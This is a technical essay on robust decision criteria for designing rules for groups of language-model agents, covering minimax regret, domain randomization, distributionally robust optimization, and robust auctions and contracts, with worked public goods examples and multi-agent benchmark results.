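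When every scenario gets equal odds, the best choice can depend on how one divides the scenarios. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, describes an investor comparing four stocks under three economic scenarios. With equal odds, the fourth stock has the best average payoff, 41 against 40.3 for the second. Splitting the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, changes no payoffs but counts that scenario twice. The second stock then has the best average, 42.5 against 36.25 for the fourth.

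The same thing can happen with a collection of simulated games. If a designer tests rules on one game with m = 1.5 and one with m = 0.75, the average multiplier is 1.125 and the best choice is to contribute everything. If the collection has three versions of the second game that differ only in the players' names, the average multiplier is 0.94 and the best choice is to contribute nothing. The worst-case criterion and minimax regret don't have this problem, because a duplicate game changes neither a minimum nor a maximum.

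### How cautious the worst case is

The worst-case criterion provides a guarantee and requires no probabilities, but it ignores everything except the worst game. In the contribution example, the answer would still be x = 0 if the multiplier could be as high as 5, or if m = 0.75 were very unlikely. According to Puppe and Schlag (2006), a central objection to the criterion is that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low these are. Suppose that in one possible game an outside event leaves every agent with 5 tokens a round whatever the rule. All the rules then have the same worst case, so the criterion can't distinguish between them. Regret in that game is zero for every rule, so the game doesn't affect the minimax-regret choice.

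The criterion can also make evidence useless. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) describes a person deciding whether to use a ladder that might be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit. Using it gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. Someone who wants to limit the worst outcome will throw the ladder away no matter how many tests indicate that it is sound, because a test that might be wrong does not rule out losing 10.

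In the public goods game, a designer who applied the worst-case criterion would ignore a test of the multiplier. Suppose a free test distinguishes m = 1.5 from m = 0.75 and is right nine times out of ten. The agents can guarantee an average of 10 tokens at m = 0.75 only by contributing nothing, whatever the result. A designer who minimizes the largest expected regret would have them contribute 10 tokens if the test indicates 1.5 and about 0.9 if it indicates 0.75. This cuts the largest expected regret from 1.67 without the test to 0.45.

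*Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors* (Zhang, 2021) considers a similar case in auction design, where a seller knows only the most that each bidder might be willing to pay for each item. In the worst case, no bidder values any item, so under the worst-case criterion the seller might as well keep everything. Minimax regret leads to a usable design with a separate auction for each item, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid or a randomly drawn minimum price, whichever is higher.

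Sometimes a designer needs a guarantee. If agents need 9 tokens a round to keep running, a rule that leaves them with 8.33 at m = 0.75 is useless. But this need is better expressed in the welfare measure than in the criterion. If the designer counts an agent's failure as a large enough loss, minimax regret gives x = 4, the largest contribution that still leaves 9 tokens at m = 0.75. The worst-case criterion still gives x = 0, which forgoes 2 tokens at m = 1.5 for a margin the agents do not need.

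### Savage's case for regret

Savage called regret "loss" because he thought "regret" was too emotional and wrongly suggested that people find out afterwards what they missed. Wald had always published his rule in terms of the worst outcome, but in conversation he credited the regret version to Savage and was tentatively sympathetic to it. Savage had thought the idea was Wald's, because the two versions are identical when the best possible outcome in every state is zero, as it is in the problems Wald treated as typical.

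Savage makes a modest case for minimizing the largest regret. Suppose someone recommends another option based on long experience or a tip. A person using the rule can reply that their own choice can't fall short of the best by more than a known amount, while the other option might fall short by much more. Savage found this persuasive when the known amount is small compared with what the serious alternatives could lose. He thought it often is, because observations are easy to get, as in the example with the test.

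By that standard, the argument for contributing 6.67 tokens without a test is not very strong. Compared with contributing 10, contributing 6.67 reduces the largest regret from 2.5 to 1.67, but it also reduces average welfare under equal odds from 11.25 to 10.83. It looks much better compared with contributing nothing, because it cuts the largest regret by two thirds and raises average welfare.

Savage himself gives an example in which minimizing the largest regret is a poor choice. The task is to estimate the probability that a coin lands heads from a very large number of tosses, and the penalty is the square of the error. The estimate that minimizes the largest regret is the observed share of heads moved slightly towards one half. When the true probability is one half, this estimate is better than the observed share by 0.64 percent. When it is 0.6, the observed share is already better by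 3.5 percent. Most people would prefer the observed share unless they had special reason to think the coin was almost exactly fair. Savage concluded that the rule is "at best a rule of thumb", and in the preface to the 1972 edition he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

### When an added option changes the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change which of the others ranks first. Savage credits this objection to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Suppose a designer has three rules to choose from: contribute 10, 6 or 0 tokens. A fourth rule then becomes available, under which each agent borrows 2 tokens a round without interest, contributes 12 and repays the loan.

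| Rule | Welfare at m = 1.5 | Welfare at m = 0.75 | Largest regret among three rules | Largest regret among four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute 10 | 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| Contribute 6 | 13 | 8.5 | **2** | 3 |
| Contribute 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Borrow 2, contribute 12 | 16 | 7 | – | 3 |

Adding the borrowing rule to the other three changes the designer's choice from "contribute 6" to "contribute 10", even though "contribute 10" was already available with the same payoffs. The borrowing rule raises the best possible welfare at m = 1.5 from 15 to 16, which adds 1 to the regret of every other rule there. This increases the largest regret of "contribute 6", which was at m = 1.5, but not that of "contribute 10", which is at m = 0.75. Under the other three criteria, a new option may win, but it can't reverse the order of the old ones.

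Savage compares this to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken. He replies that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. People use it where they have no workable idea of what is best, and a consistent ranking of all options would require probabilities they lack. He adds that the reversal is less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck when it hears that goose is available.

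Later theorists identified exactly which added options can do this. The usual condition is that irrelevant options should make no difference. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) replaces it with a weaker condition that covers only options that are never strictly best. Minimax regret satisfies this weaker condition because regret depends on the other rules only through the best score in each game. The borrowing rule would therefore have no influence without its advantage at m = 1.5.

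For automated search, this means that bad rules in the archive do no harm, but finding a better rule for a single game can change the ranking of all the others. The search also underestimates regret in any game for which it has not yet found a good rule. How serious the objection is depends on where the new benchmark comes from. If the borrowing rule is really available, 15 tokens at m = 1.5 is no longer the best the group could do, and the designer can reasonably take that into account. If the rule scored 16 only because of a lucky simulation, the ranking has changed for no good reason.

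### Unlisted games and disobedient agents

All four criteria take the set of possible games as given, and Manski notes that decision theory does not try to handle possibilities the decision maker has not thought of. If the multiplier turned out to be 0.5, which is outside the assumed range, contributing 6.67 tokens would leave each agent with 6.67 tokens. The regret would be 3.33, twice the maximum calculated for that range. Including 0.5 from the start would lower the minimax-regret contribution to 5 tokens and raise the largest regret to 2.5. The upper end of the range matters too, because regret in Zhang's auctions has no finite maximum unless the seller can put an upper bound on the bidders' values.

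The example also leaves out punishment and elimination, and it assumes that the designer knows W exactly and that a token is worth the same to every agent.

Its least realistic assumption is that everyone obeys. Niranjani and colleagues' agents nearly always did, but nothing forced them to, and other agents might not. In Kumar and colleagues' public goods experiments on rival factions, one side starts with cooperative rules and the other with rules for free-riding. Suppose that three of six agents contribute 10 tokens and three contribute nothing. At m = 1.5, average welfare is 12.5 tokens, more than the 10 each agent would have if nobody contributed. But the free-riders get 17.5 each and the obedient agents only 7.5. At m = 0.75, the obedient agents get 3.75. If the designer measures welfare by the worst-off agent, contributing nothing is the best fixed amount at both ends of the range,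 so all four criteria give x = 0.

Disobedience also makes W harder to define, because W then depends on what the agents choose to do under each rule. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, study a designer who knows the range of the agents' possible payoffs but not the probabilities. In their model, the agents are equally uncertain about one another, and each picks the strategy that minimizes its own largest regret. They prove that if the game is finite and agents can randomize, there is a combination of strategies in which every agent minimizes its largest regret given the others' strategies. In the public goods game, a selfish agent has no regret if it contributes nothing, so without enforcement a group of such agents would ignore whatever x the designer chose.

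## Searching over randomly varied games

The highest average is the easiest of the four criteria to build into an existing search, because the program already averages scores over repeated runs. The only change needed, called domain randomization, is to run each candidate in several different games instead of one.

### The procedure

Applied to rule sets, the method has four steps:

1. The designer lists the features of the game that might change, such as the multiplier, the group size or the cost of punishment, and chooses a range for each.
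2. The program draws n games, g₁ to gₙ, at random from these ranges.
3. It simulates a group that follows the candidate rule set r in each game and calculates the average score, [W(r, g₁) + … + W(r, gₙ)] / n.
4. It keeps the candidates with the best averages, has a language model revise them and tests the new versions in the same way.

In a randomized search, the prompts would also have to give the model the range of multipliers instead of the single multiplier that Niranjani and colleagues gave it. The agents would then need some way to learn the multiplier in their own game.

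Varying the game can give different scores to rules that used to tie. At m = 1.5, "contribute 10" and "contribute 10 if m exceeds 1, otherwise nothing" have the same score. If m is equally likely to be anything from 0.75 to 1.5, the first rule averages 11.25 tokens per agent per round and the second 11.67.

Roboticists developed domain randomization in the 2010s so that controllers trained in simulation would work on real machines. They randomly varied friction, mass, lighting and other features, hoping the real world would be one more variation. Random variation is now common in research on training agents. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from 2020 to 2025, including robot tasks, survival games and XLand, a large space of computer-generated multi-agent games. But no study published in 2026 or earlier seems to evolve written rules for a group over many payoff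 settings.

Searching over randomly varied games requires a welfare measure that is comparable across games. The stability score of Niranjani and colleagues is not, because it measures wealth against a benchmark that shrinks as m falls. Suppose the search uses two games, one with m = 1.5 and one with m = 0.75, and nobody punishes anyone. Full contribution scores 0.475 in both. Contributing nothing scores 0.35 in the first and 0.6 in the second, which also averages 0.475. The two strategies would therefore tie, although full contribution leaves the agents with more tokens on average.

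The features to vary should also include some that ought not to matter. For example, multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged in theory. But in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), most of the language models, with the exception of GPT, moved further from four textbook strategies as the payoffs grew, so a rule set tested at one scale could work differently at another. Two models could also cooperate equally often while following quite different strategies.

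### Rare games and the choice of range

A search that ranks rules by average gain can select one that does serious harm in a few games. Suppose that under one rule the group gains 1 token in 95 percent of games and loses 10 in the other 5 percent. The average gain is 0.45 tokens, so the search ranks this rule above one that changes nothing.

Random sampling makes the problem worse. If the program tests the rule on ten randomly drawn games, there is a 60 percent chance that none of them is harmful, and the rule then appears to gain a full token. The designer can fix this sampling error by always including a harmful game and giving its score a weight of 5 percent, but the rule still scores highest with the correct weights. A designer who finds the loss unacceptable needs a different criterion, which is one reason researchers have compared domain randomization with regret-based methods.

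The range is also the designer's guess. If Niranjani and colleagues had varied the multiplier between 1.2 and 1.8, full contribution would have been best in every game, and the search could have returned the same harmful rule. A very wide range has a drawback too, because the program also simulates games that may never occur, and the results affect which rule it chooses. The method can't determine the right range, so the designer has to rely on evidence about how payoffs have changed in the past or knowledge of what could change them.

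### How many simulations a candidate needs

Simulated scores are partly luck. If single runs of a rule set have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n, so it takes four times as many runs to halve the error. Kumar and colleagues ran each candidate twice during their search, and Niranjani and colleagues ran each one only once. The standard deviations that Kumar and colleagues report for three of their rule sets give these standard errors:

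| Rule set | 1 run | 2 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Written by Claude in one attempt | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Evolved | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The evolved rules are the least noisy, probably because agents have less room to interpret a specific instruction in different ways. If so, chance has the most influence early in a search, when the rules are still vague.

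Selection turns these errors into a bias. Suppose 30 candidates are equally good and each has the standard error of Claude's rules after two runs. The one with the highest score will look better than it is by about 0.043 on average. With ten runs each, the figure falls to 0.019. For the winning rule set of Kumar and colleagues, the published averages imply a drop from 0.577 in the two runs that selected it to about 0.551 in the eight later ones. (They also give 0.570 as the highest of all ten scores, which is impossible if two of them average 0.577.)

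Gallego's coding agent had 46 rejected iterations, three of which were reruns to measure the noise. In one experiment, it increased the number of random seeds per evaluation from 5 to 12, which reduces the standard error by only 35 percent.

All these figures are for repeated runs of a single game. Drawing different games adds to the variation, because some games have higher payoffs than others. Even if the agents always follow the rule, varying the multiplier m between 0.75 and 1.5 gives welfare under "contribute 10" a standard deviation of 2.17 tokens. On average, welfare is 1.25 tokens higher under this rule than under "contribute nothing". If the program tried each candidate in one random game, it would rank "contribute 10" below "contribute nothing" a third of the time. With two games this would happen 22 percent of the time, and with ten games 3 percent.

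A remedy that takes little compute is to test all candidates in the same games. The conditional rule beats "contribute 10" by 0.42 tokens on average. If the program draws separate games for each rule, it needs about 172 games per rule before this difference is twice its standard error. If both rules play the same games, 12 are enough, because a generous draw helps both equally. Chance during play would raise both numbers. The program should also replace the shared games occasionally, because the rules may otherwise overfit to those 12.

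Testing each candidate on even 12 games would be expensive with language-model agents. A search by Kumar and colleagues ran roughly 180 simulations and cost $50 to $100. With the same number of candidates and 12 games for each, a search would take about 1,080 simulations and cost $300 to $600. Time may be a bigger obstacle, since a single simulation took Niranjani and colleagues 1.5 to 2.5 hours, although many can run in parallel.

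### New seeds, new payoffs, new games

A final test shows only that a rule set still works under the changes the test makes. New random seeds change chance events, such as where resources lie. New payoff values change the rewards within the same game, and a new game changes what the agents can do and what they need from each other. Most studies of evolved rules test only with new seeds.

The study that tests the widest range of changes, *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026), is about rules for sharing information. It uses a game in which ten agents combine elements to discover new ones, such as steam from water and fire. The game has 720 elements. After each step, a program determines which agents receive which records of past combinations, and the group's score is the number of different elements its members have discovered.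 A language model wrote and revised these programs over 200 iterations, with 30 simulations for each valid candidate. Running this many simulations was practical because the agents in the search chose their moves with a fairly simple formula instead of a language model.

The best programs from five searches beat the best standard method by 33 percent on average. Colas and colleagues then tested them unchanged under other conditions:

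| Change | Lead over standard methods |
|---|---|
| 6 agents | 17% |
| 20 agents | 49% |
| Language-model agents | 16% |
| Agents that choose at random | 18% |
| Only elements within three steps of the start | 12% |
| Three of the four starting elements | 25% |
| Different starting elements for each agent | 20% |

The programs transferred well even though the search used only one setting. One likely reason is that they respond to what the agents know. Several of them share only elements that few agents have, and one sends records of failed combinations to agents that could make the same mistake. When Colas and colleagues kept the timing and recipients of the messages but chose the contents at random, the average score of the top programs fell from 88 to 67, about the same as with no sharing.

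This is encouraging for rules that depend on circumstances, but it is an easier test than lowering the multiplier below 1, because none of the changes makes the right behavior wrong. The agents' interests do not conflict, and useful information remains useful in every variant.

| Study | Games in the search | Most demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | One grid world | New runs of the same game |
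| Gallego | Two games, searched separately | New seeds, which also decided which edits to keep |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Three games, searched separately | Two new payoff values in one game |
| Colas and colleagues | One discovery game | Altered versions of the game and different agents |

Only Niranjani and colleagues tested new payoff values in a game where agents' interests conflict. Their comparison at the original payoffs was less strict, because the ten test seeds included the one used in the search. Their grid-world rules have the same seven names, in the same order, as those of Kumar and colleagues, although the search reportedly began with an empty rule set. If the rules came from the earlier study, the good result they produced in an 80-turn game would be some evidence that they transfer from the original 40 turns.

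No study in the table tested its rules in a game left out of the search. The "Universal" search of Niranjani and colleagues comes closest in design, but they report no scores for it. Even good scores would not show that the rules work in new games, because the search used all three games. A better test would be to search in two of the games and try the rules in the third.

The Universal search could also succeed without finding anything general. A rule set could have one section for each game, with "contribute 10" in the section on public goods. Because the multiplier stays at 1.5, the search would not penalize that rule. Adding more kinds of games does not protect against a change in payoffs within one of them.

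### Millions of hidden rules in OpenSocialJax

OpenSocialJax, which Guo and colleagues released in October 2026, could supply the varied games for such a search. So far they have used it to test agents, not rule sets. It has two five-agent games, both based on older games. Each episode has a randomly generated map and hidden rules, which stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps. The agents cannot talk to each other, but each can carry its own notes from one trial to the next.

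In OpenCleanup, as in Cleanup, apples grow only while the river is clean enough. To clean it, agents must combine two tools in the right order. There are 16 ordered pairs, and seven of them have different useful effects, which gives 57,657,600 possible rule sets. In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colors and three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules determine which stage of each color gives the most reward and which regrows fastest, and there are 60,466,176 possible sets of these rules. An eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain nearby.

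The games vary less than these numbers suggest. An apple in OpenCleanup is always worth one point, and cleaning always makes more apples grow. In OpenHarvest, the three stages of each color always have the same three reward levels in a different order. The agents have to discover which tool or apple is best, but no setting corresponds to a multiplier below 1, where cooperation becomes harmful. To test for that payoff shift, a designer would have to add games in which cleaning lowers the total reward.

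Guo and colleagues tested eight language models in teams of five identical agents. Each model played three episodes of each game, and all models faced the same three sets of hidden rules.

| Model | OpenCleanup: step of first apple, trial 1 / later trials | OpenHarvest: payoffs known by the end | OpenHarvest: apples eaten at best stage | OpenHarvest: points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 / 47 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
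| GPT-6-Sol | 145 / 74 | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 209 / 179 | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 142 / 94 | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 299 / 188 | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 / 153 | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 / 257 | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 / 75 | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

All the models learned from the first trial of OpenCleanup, but knowing the rules did not guarantee good results. DeepSeek's agents knew as many of the OpenHarvest payoffs as Claude's but earned a third less, partly because they ate most of their apples too early. No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. In OpenCleanup, most teams came to rely on fewer cleaners. Four of the models also cleaned less in total and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding and not just a division of labor.

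Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning while two others almost stopped, and the team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped limiting its harvest once the others had stripped the trees, and the orchard died about as quickly as in the teams without Claude.

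With only three episodes per game, a different draw of hidden rules could change the ranking of the closely matched models. So few episodes could also easily leave out rare settings in which a model does very badly.

After one trial of OpenHarvest, a Claude agent in a team of copies wrote in its notes, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." From the third trial on, nearly all of Claude's agents concluded that holding back did not benefit them, because the others would eat the apples anyway. A shared rule set might help, and a designer could test this by giving all five agents the first agent's rule at the start and running them in many randomly generated orchards.

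## Optimizing against the least favourable distribution of games

The rule that gains 1 token in 95 percent of games and loses 10 in the rest makes a gain on average, but it would make a loss if more than one game in eleven were harmful. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) guards against underestimating the share of harmful games by choosing the rule with the highest worst-case average across the distributions in the ambiguity set A.

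The least favourable distribution is the one an adversary would pick from A after seeing the rule. If A allows between 2 and 8 percent of games to be harmful, the adversary picks 8 percent. The rule above still gains 0.12 tokens on average, so it beats a rule that changes nothing. If A goes up to 12 percent, the rule loses 0.32 tokens and the designer rejects it.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a 2024 survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Most of the work since then concerns which distributions to include in A.

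### Three kinds of ambiguity set

Suppose a designer knows only that the multiplier in the public goods game has always been between 0.75 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.125. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution on that range with that mean. For a fixed contribution, average welfare depends only on the mean, so the best amount is still 10, and it yields an average of 11.25 tokens under every distribution in the set.

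The conditional rule, under which agents contribute only if m exceeds 1, has the same guarantee, because m might always be exactly 1.125. Knowing the variance as well may not help. If all multipliers in the range are equally likely, the variance is about 0.047. A distribution that gives m = 1 a probability of 3/4 and m = 1.5 a probability of 1/4 has the same mean and variance, but m never falls below 1. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of sets based on means and variances, because very different distributions can have the same mean and variance. The sets therefore include some distributions that a designer with enough data could rule out.

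A designer with data on past games can instead start from a reference distribution, usually the observed frequencies, and include every distribution close to it. One measure of closeness is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the earlier example, where the probability of m = 0.75 could be off by d, this distance was at most d, and the best contribution switched from 10 to 0 at d = 1/6. Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(g) × log[P(g)/Q(g)] over all games, where Q is the reference distribution and P is the distribution compared with it. The switch then comes at a divergence of 0.057, which most people would find harder to interpret. The divergence is also infinite if P includes a game to which Q gives no probability. If Q is the observed frequencies, a set based on this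 measure therefore excludes every distribution that includes a game missing from the data, however large the designer makes the set.

A set defined by the Wasserstein distance can include games that are missing from the reference distribution. Kuhn and colleagues describe this distance as the least effort needed to move one pile of sand into the shape of another. Suppose the reference distribution contains only m = 1.5, the value in the original search. A set with a Wasserstein radius of 0.2 includes the case where m is always 1.3, and the case where m is 0.75 in 27 percent of games and 1.5 in the rest. Full contribution guarantees 13 tokens under this set, and it is better than contributing nothing up to a radius of 0.5.

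*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared Wasserstein and divergence sets in a problem with uncertain demand. The worst distribution in the Wasserstein set had a plausible shape, while the worst one in the divergence set was split into disconnected pieces. But the Wasserstein approach requires a distance between games. The designer can compare two multipliers by subtracting one from the other, but it is much less clear how to measure the distance between a public goods game and a trading game.

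### The average of the worst cases

One version of DRO is easy to add to any search that keeps a list of scores. Suppose the program has tested a rule in n games and gives each a reference probability of 1/n. The designer allows the likelihood ratio, which is a game's true probability divided by its reference probability, to be at most 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1. No game can then have a probability above 1/(αn).

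The adversary wants the lowest possible average. Moving probability from a higher score to a lower one always reduces it, so the adversary gives the lowest score as much probability as the limit allows, then the next lowest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. If αn is a whole number k, the k lowest scores receive 1/k each and the others receive nothing. The result is

lowest average over A = average of the k lowest scores.

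Researchers in finance call this conditional value at risk. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives the general version with the factor 1/α, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) covers the case of equally weighted scores.

Suppose the program draws ten games with multipliers 0.78, 0.84, 0.93, 1.02, 1.09, 1.16, 1.24, 1.33, 1.41 and 1.47. Under "contribute 10", the scores in tokens are ten times the multipliers. The three lowest scores are 7.8, 8.4 and 9.3, which average 8.5.

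| Scores in the average | Largest factor allowed | Contribute 10 | Contribute 0 | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 | 11.27 | 10 | 11.72 |
| Lowest seven | 1.43 | 10.09 | 10 | 10.73 |
| Lowest six | 1.67 | 9.70 | 10 | 10.45 |
| Lowest three | 3.33 | 8.50 | 10 | 10 |
| Lowest one | 10 | 7.80 | 10 | 10 |

Full contribution is better than contributing nothing only if the factor is below about 1.5. On the lowest three scores, the conditional rule ties with "contribute 0" because it also has everyone contribute nothing in those three games. A search using only this criterion might keep either rule.

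*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a formula that breaks such ties. It applies when each game keeps a fixed share of its original probability and the adversary can redistribute only the rest. The lowest average the adversary can produce is then a weighted sum of the plain average and the average of the worst cases. If each game keeps half its probability and the adversary can concentrate the other half on the lowest three scores, "contribute 10" gets 9.89, "contribute 0" gets 10 and the conditional rule gets 10.86.

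The criterion can also select runs that scored low by chance rather than because of the game. Given the spread that Kumar and colleagues report for the rules Claude wrote in one attempt, the lowest three of ten runs would average about 0.03 below the mean even if all ten used the same game. For the evolved rules, the gap would be less than 0.01. A designer who wants to find harmful games should therefore run each game several times and average its results before sorting. The designer should also use more games, since with ten games the criterion depends on only three.

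### Robust prices and auctions

Most of what is known about robust rules of interaction comes from economics, where the rules are prices, auctions and contracts. In the simplest case, a seller has one item and one buyer, and knows only that the buyer's value for the item averages $50 and never exceeds $100. If the seller sets a fixed price, the least favourable distribution puts the buyer's value either just below that price or at $100. The best fixed price is about $29, which guarantees average revenue of $8.58.

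A random price does much better. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen (2022), in *Distributional Robustness*, credit the solution to Carrasco and colleagues, who found that the seller should draw the price from a log-uniform distribution. This makes a price between $20 and $40 as likely as one between $40 and $80. In this example prices run from $18.67 to $100, and the guarantee is $18.67. A buyer with a value of v dollars, if v is at least 18.67, pays on average

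(v − 18.67) / 1.678,

where 1.678 is the natural logarithm of 100/18.67. This is a straight line in v, so rearranging the buyer's possible values around the same mean doesn't change the average payment as long as they stay above $18.67. Values below that only help the seller, because the formula would give a negative payment and the buyer actually pays zero.

Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen extend the result to two bidders whose values come independently from the same unknown distribution. The best auction is a second-price auction with a randomly drawn minimum price, in which the winner pays the other bid or the minimum, whichever is higher. With three or more bidders, they can calculate the best random minimum price for this kind of auction, but some other kind does better.

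In *An Optimal Distributionally Robust Auction*, Suzdaltsev (2020) allows bidders' values to be correlated and rules out random prices, partly because a seller may find it hard to commit to them. The seller knows each bidder's mean value and an upper bound on the values. One optimal auction converts each bid into a score with a linear formula, and the highest score wins unless it is negative. Bidders with higher expected values get lower scores for the same bid, which increases competition. If there are enough similar bidders, a second-price auction without a minimum price is also optimal.

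### Contracts for agents with unknown abilities

A designer may not know everything an agent can do. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) considers a designer who pays an agent according to its output and knows only some of the actions available to it. A contract's guarantee is the designer's worst-case payoff over whatever other actions the agent might have. Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

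In Carroll's example, the agent receives one third of the output and has a known action that would give it 400 after costs. It will switch to an unknown action only if that action gives it at least 400 after costs. The designer keeps twice what the agent receives, so the designer is guaranteed at least 800.

A bonus can be much less safe than a fixed share of output. Suppose the known action costs the agent 100 and produces 1,500. A bonus of 500 for any output of at least 1,000 would leave the agent with 400 and the designer with 1,000, the same as the one-third share. But the agent might also have a free action that produces 1,000 slightly more than 80 percent of the time and otherwise nothing. Under the bonus, the agent would prefer this action, and the designer would be left with about 400. Under the one-third share, the agent would earn only about 267 from the free action, so it would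 stay with the known one. The best linear contract here pays the agent about 26 percent of output and guarantees the designer 825.

Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different kind of uncertainty. The designer knows the average result of each level of effort on several tasks, but not how the results vary around it. Under a linear contract, the agent's expected pay depends only on the average, so the variation doesn't affect its choice. Zuo also considers teams whose members are unsure about the distribution and want to guard against that uncertainty. Unless every member's contract is linear, with or without an added fixed payment, the only robust equilibrium is one in which nobody makes any effort.

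The designer may also be able to check afterwards whether an agent told the truth. For example, a warehouse can auction storage space based on sales forecasts and later see the actual sales. In an auction with deferred inspection, the seller holds the bid as a deposit and returns part of it if the forecast was honest. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this raises expected revenue from 0.25 with a fixed price to about 0.38. That design requires knowing the distribution, but *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection* (Bayrak and Bichler, 2025) assumes only a range for the value and a range for its mean. In its solution, the buyer's net payment is linear in the bid, while the chance of getting the item rises more and more slowly as the bid increases. This solution also minimizes the largest expected regret.

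Bayrak and Bichler then compared a version of their robust auction that collects the highest possible payments with the standard auction designed for equally likely values. They tested both on mixtures of the uniform distribution and the least favourable one. The robust auction earned more when the least favourable distribution made up at least 32.4 percent of the mixture. This test favours the robust auction, since other errors in the assumed distribution might reduce the standard auction's revenue less.

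### Why robust rules are often simple

The log-uniform price and the linear contract work for much the same reason. The designer knows the mean of some quantity, and the rule makes the result linear in that quantity, so the adversary can't change the average result without changing the mean. A threshold, such as the bonus at 1,000 units of output, lets the adversary worsen the average result while keeping the mean fixed.

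The rule is simple partly because the designer knows so little, and a seller with more information needs a more complicated one. According to Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen, Carrasco and colleagues also solved the pricing problem for a seller who knows the first N moments of the distribution (the averages of the value, its square and so on up to the Nth power). The payment then follows a polynomial of degree N, adjusted so that it never falls or becomes negative.

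The best rule can be complicated even when the designer has little information. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, show that in Carroll's setting a designer can do better by drawing the agent's share at random, and that the gain can be arbitrarily large. The agent still gets a linear contract, but the designer has to choose a distribution of shares instead of a single share. Randomizing helps only if the draw doesn't affect the agent's possible actions, so it would gain nothing against an adversary who could see the share before choosing those actions. Bayrak and Bichler find that linear payments are no longer optimal when there are several bidders.

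A simple rule can also fail to be robust, as "contribute 10" shows. The guarantees also depend on agents choosing whatever gives them the highest expected payoff. Carroll's designer is sure of 800 only because the agent turns down anything worth less than 400 to it. A language-model agent that sometimes makes worse choices could leave the designer with less than 800.

### A mechanism that learns as it runs

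All these rules stay fixed once the designer chooses them. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, use DRO in a rule that changes as data come in. In their main example, a designer pays agents to label images but doesn't know the correct labels, so an agent could save effort by guessing. The designer therefore pays each agent according to whether its label matches a partner's.

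Suppose there are equally many cats and tigers, both agents are right 90 percent of the time, and looking at an image costs an agent 0.1. Each agent receives s if the labels match and loses s if they differ. If both agents look and report honestly, an agent with accuracy a receives on average

s × (2a − 1)².

With a = 0.9, the smallest payment that covers the cost of looking is s = 5/32, or about 0.156. But if both agents are really right only 80 percent of the time, this payment brings in 0.056, and they have no reason to take part. A payment of 1 works for any accuracy above about 66 percent but costs far more. The same formula gives the payments in between:

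| Accuracies covered | Smallest payment s | Average cost per agent at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% only | 0.156 | 0.100 |
| 85% and above | 0.204 | 0.131 |
| 80% and above | 0.278 | 0.178 |
| 66% and above | 1 | 0.640 |

The designer can save money by learning how accurate the agents are. Han and colleagues call their method the Distributionally Robust Adaptive Mechanism. It works as follows:

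1. At first, the designer buys correct labels from an expert and pays the agents for matching them.
2. The program uses all reports so far to estimate how likely an agent's partner is to report each label, given the agent's own observation.
3. It forms an ambiguity set of all distributions within a total variation distance η of the estimate.
4. It solves a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly, to find payments that make honest work the best choice under every distribution in the set.
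5. It uses these payments for a period about twice as long as the previous one, then returns to step 2 with more data and a smaller η.

In step 4, the program adds a safety margin δ. Under the estimated distribution, honest work must earn at least the cost of looking plus δ, lying must earn at most that cost minus δ, and guessing must lose at least δ on average. If κ is the largest payment, honesty remains the best choice for any distribution within δ/2κ of the estimate. A larger margin requires larger payments, so this ratio has an upper limit. The method therefore needs the expert at the start to bring the estimate's error within that limit.

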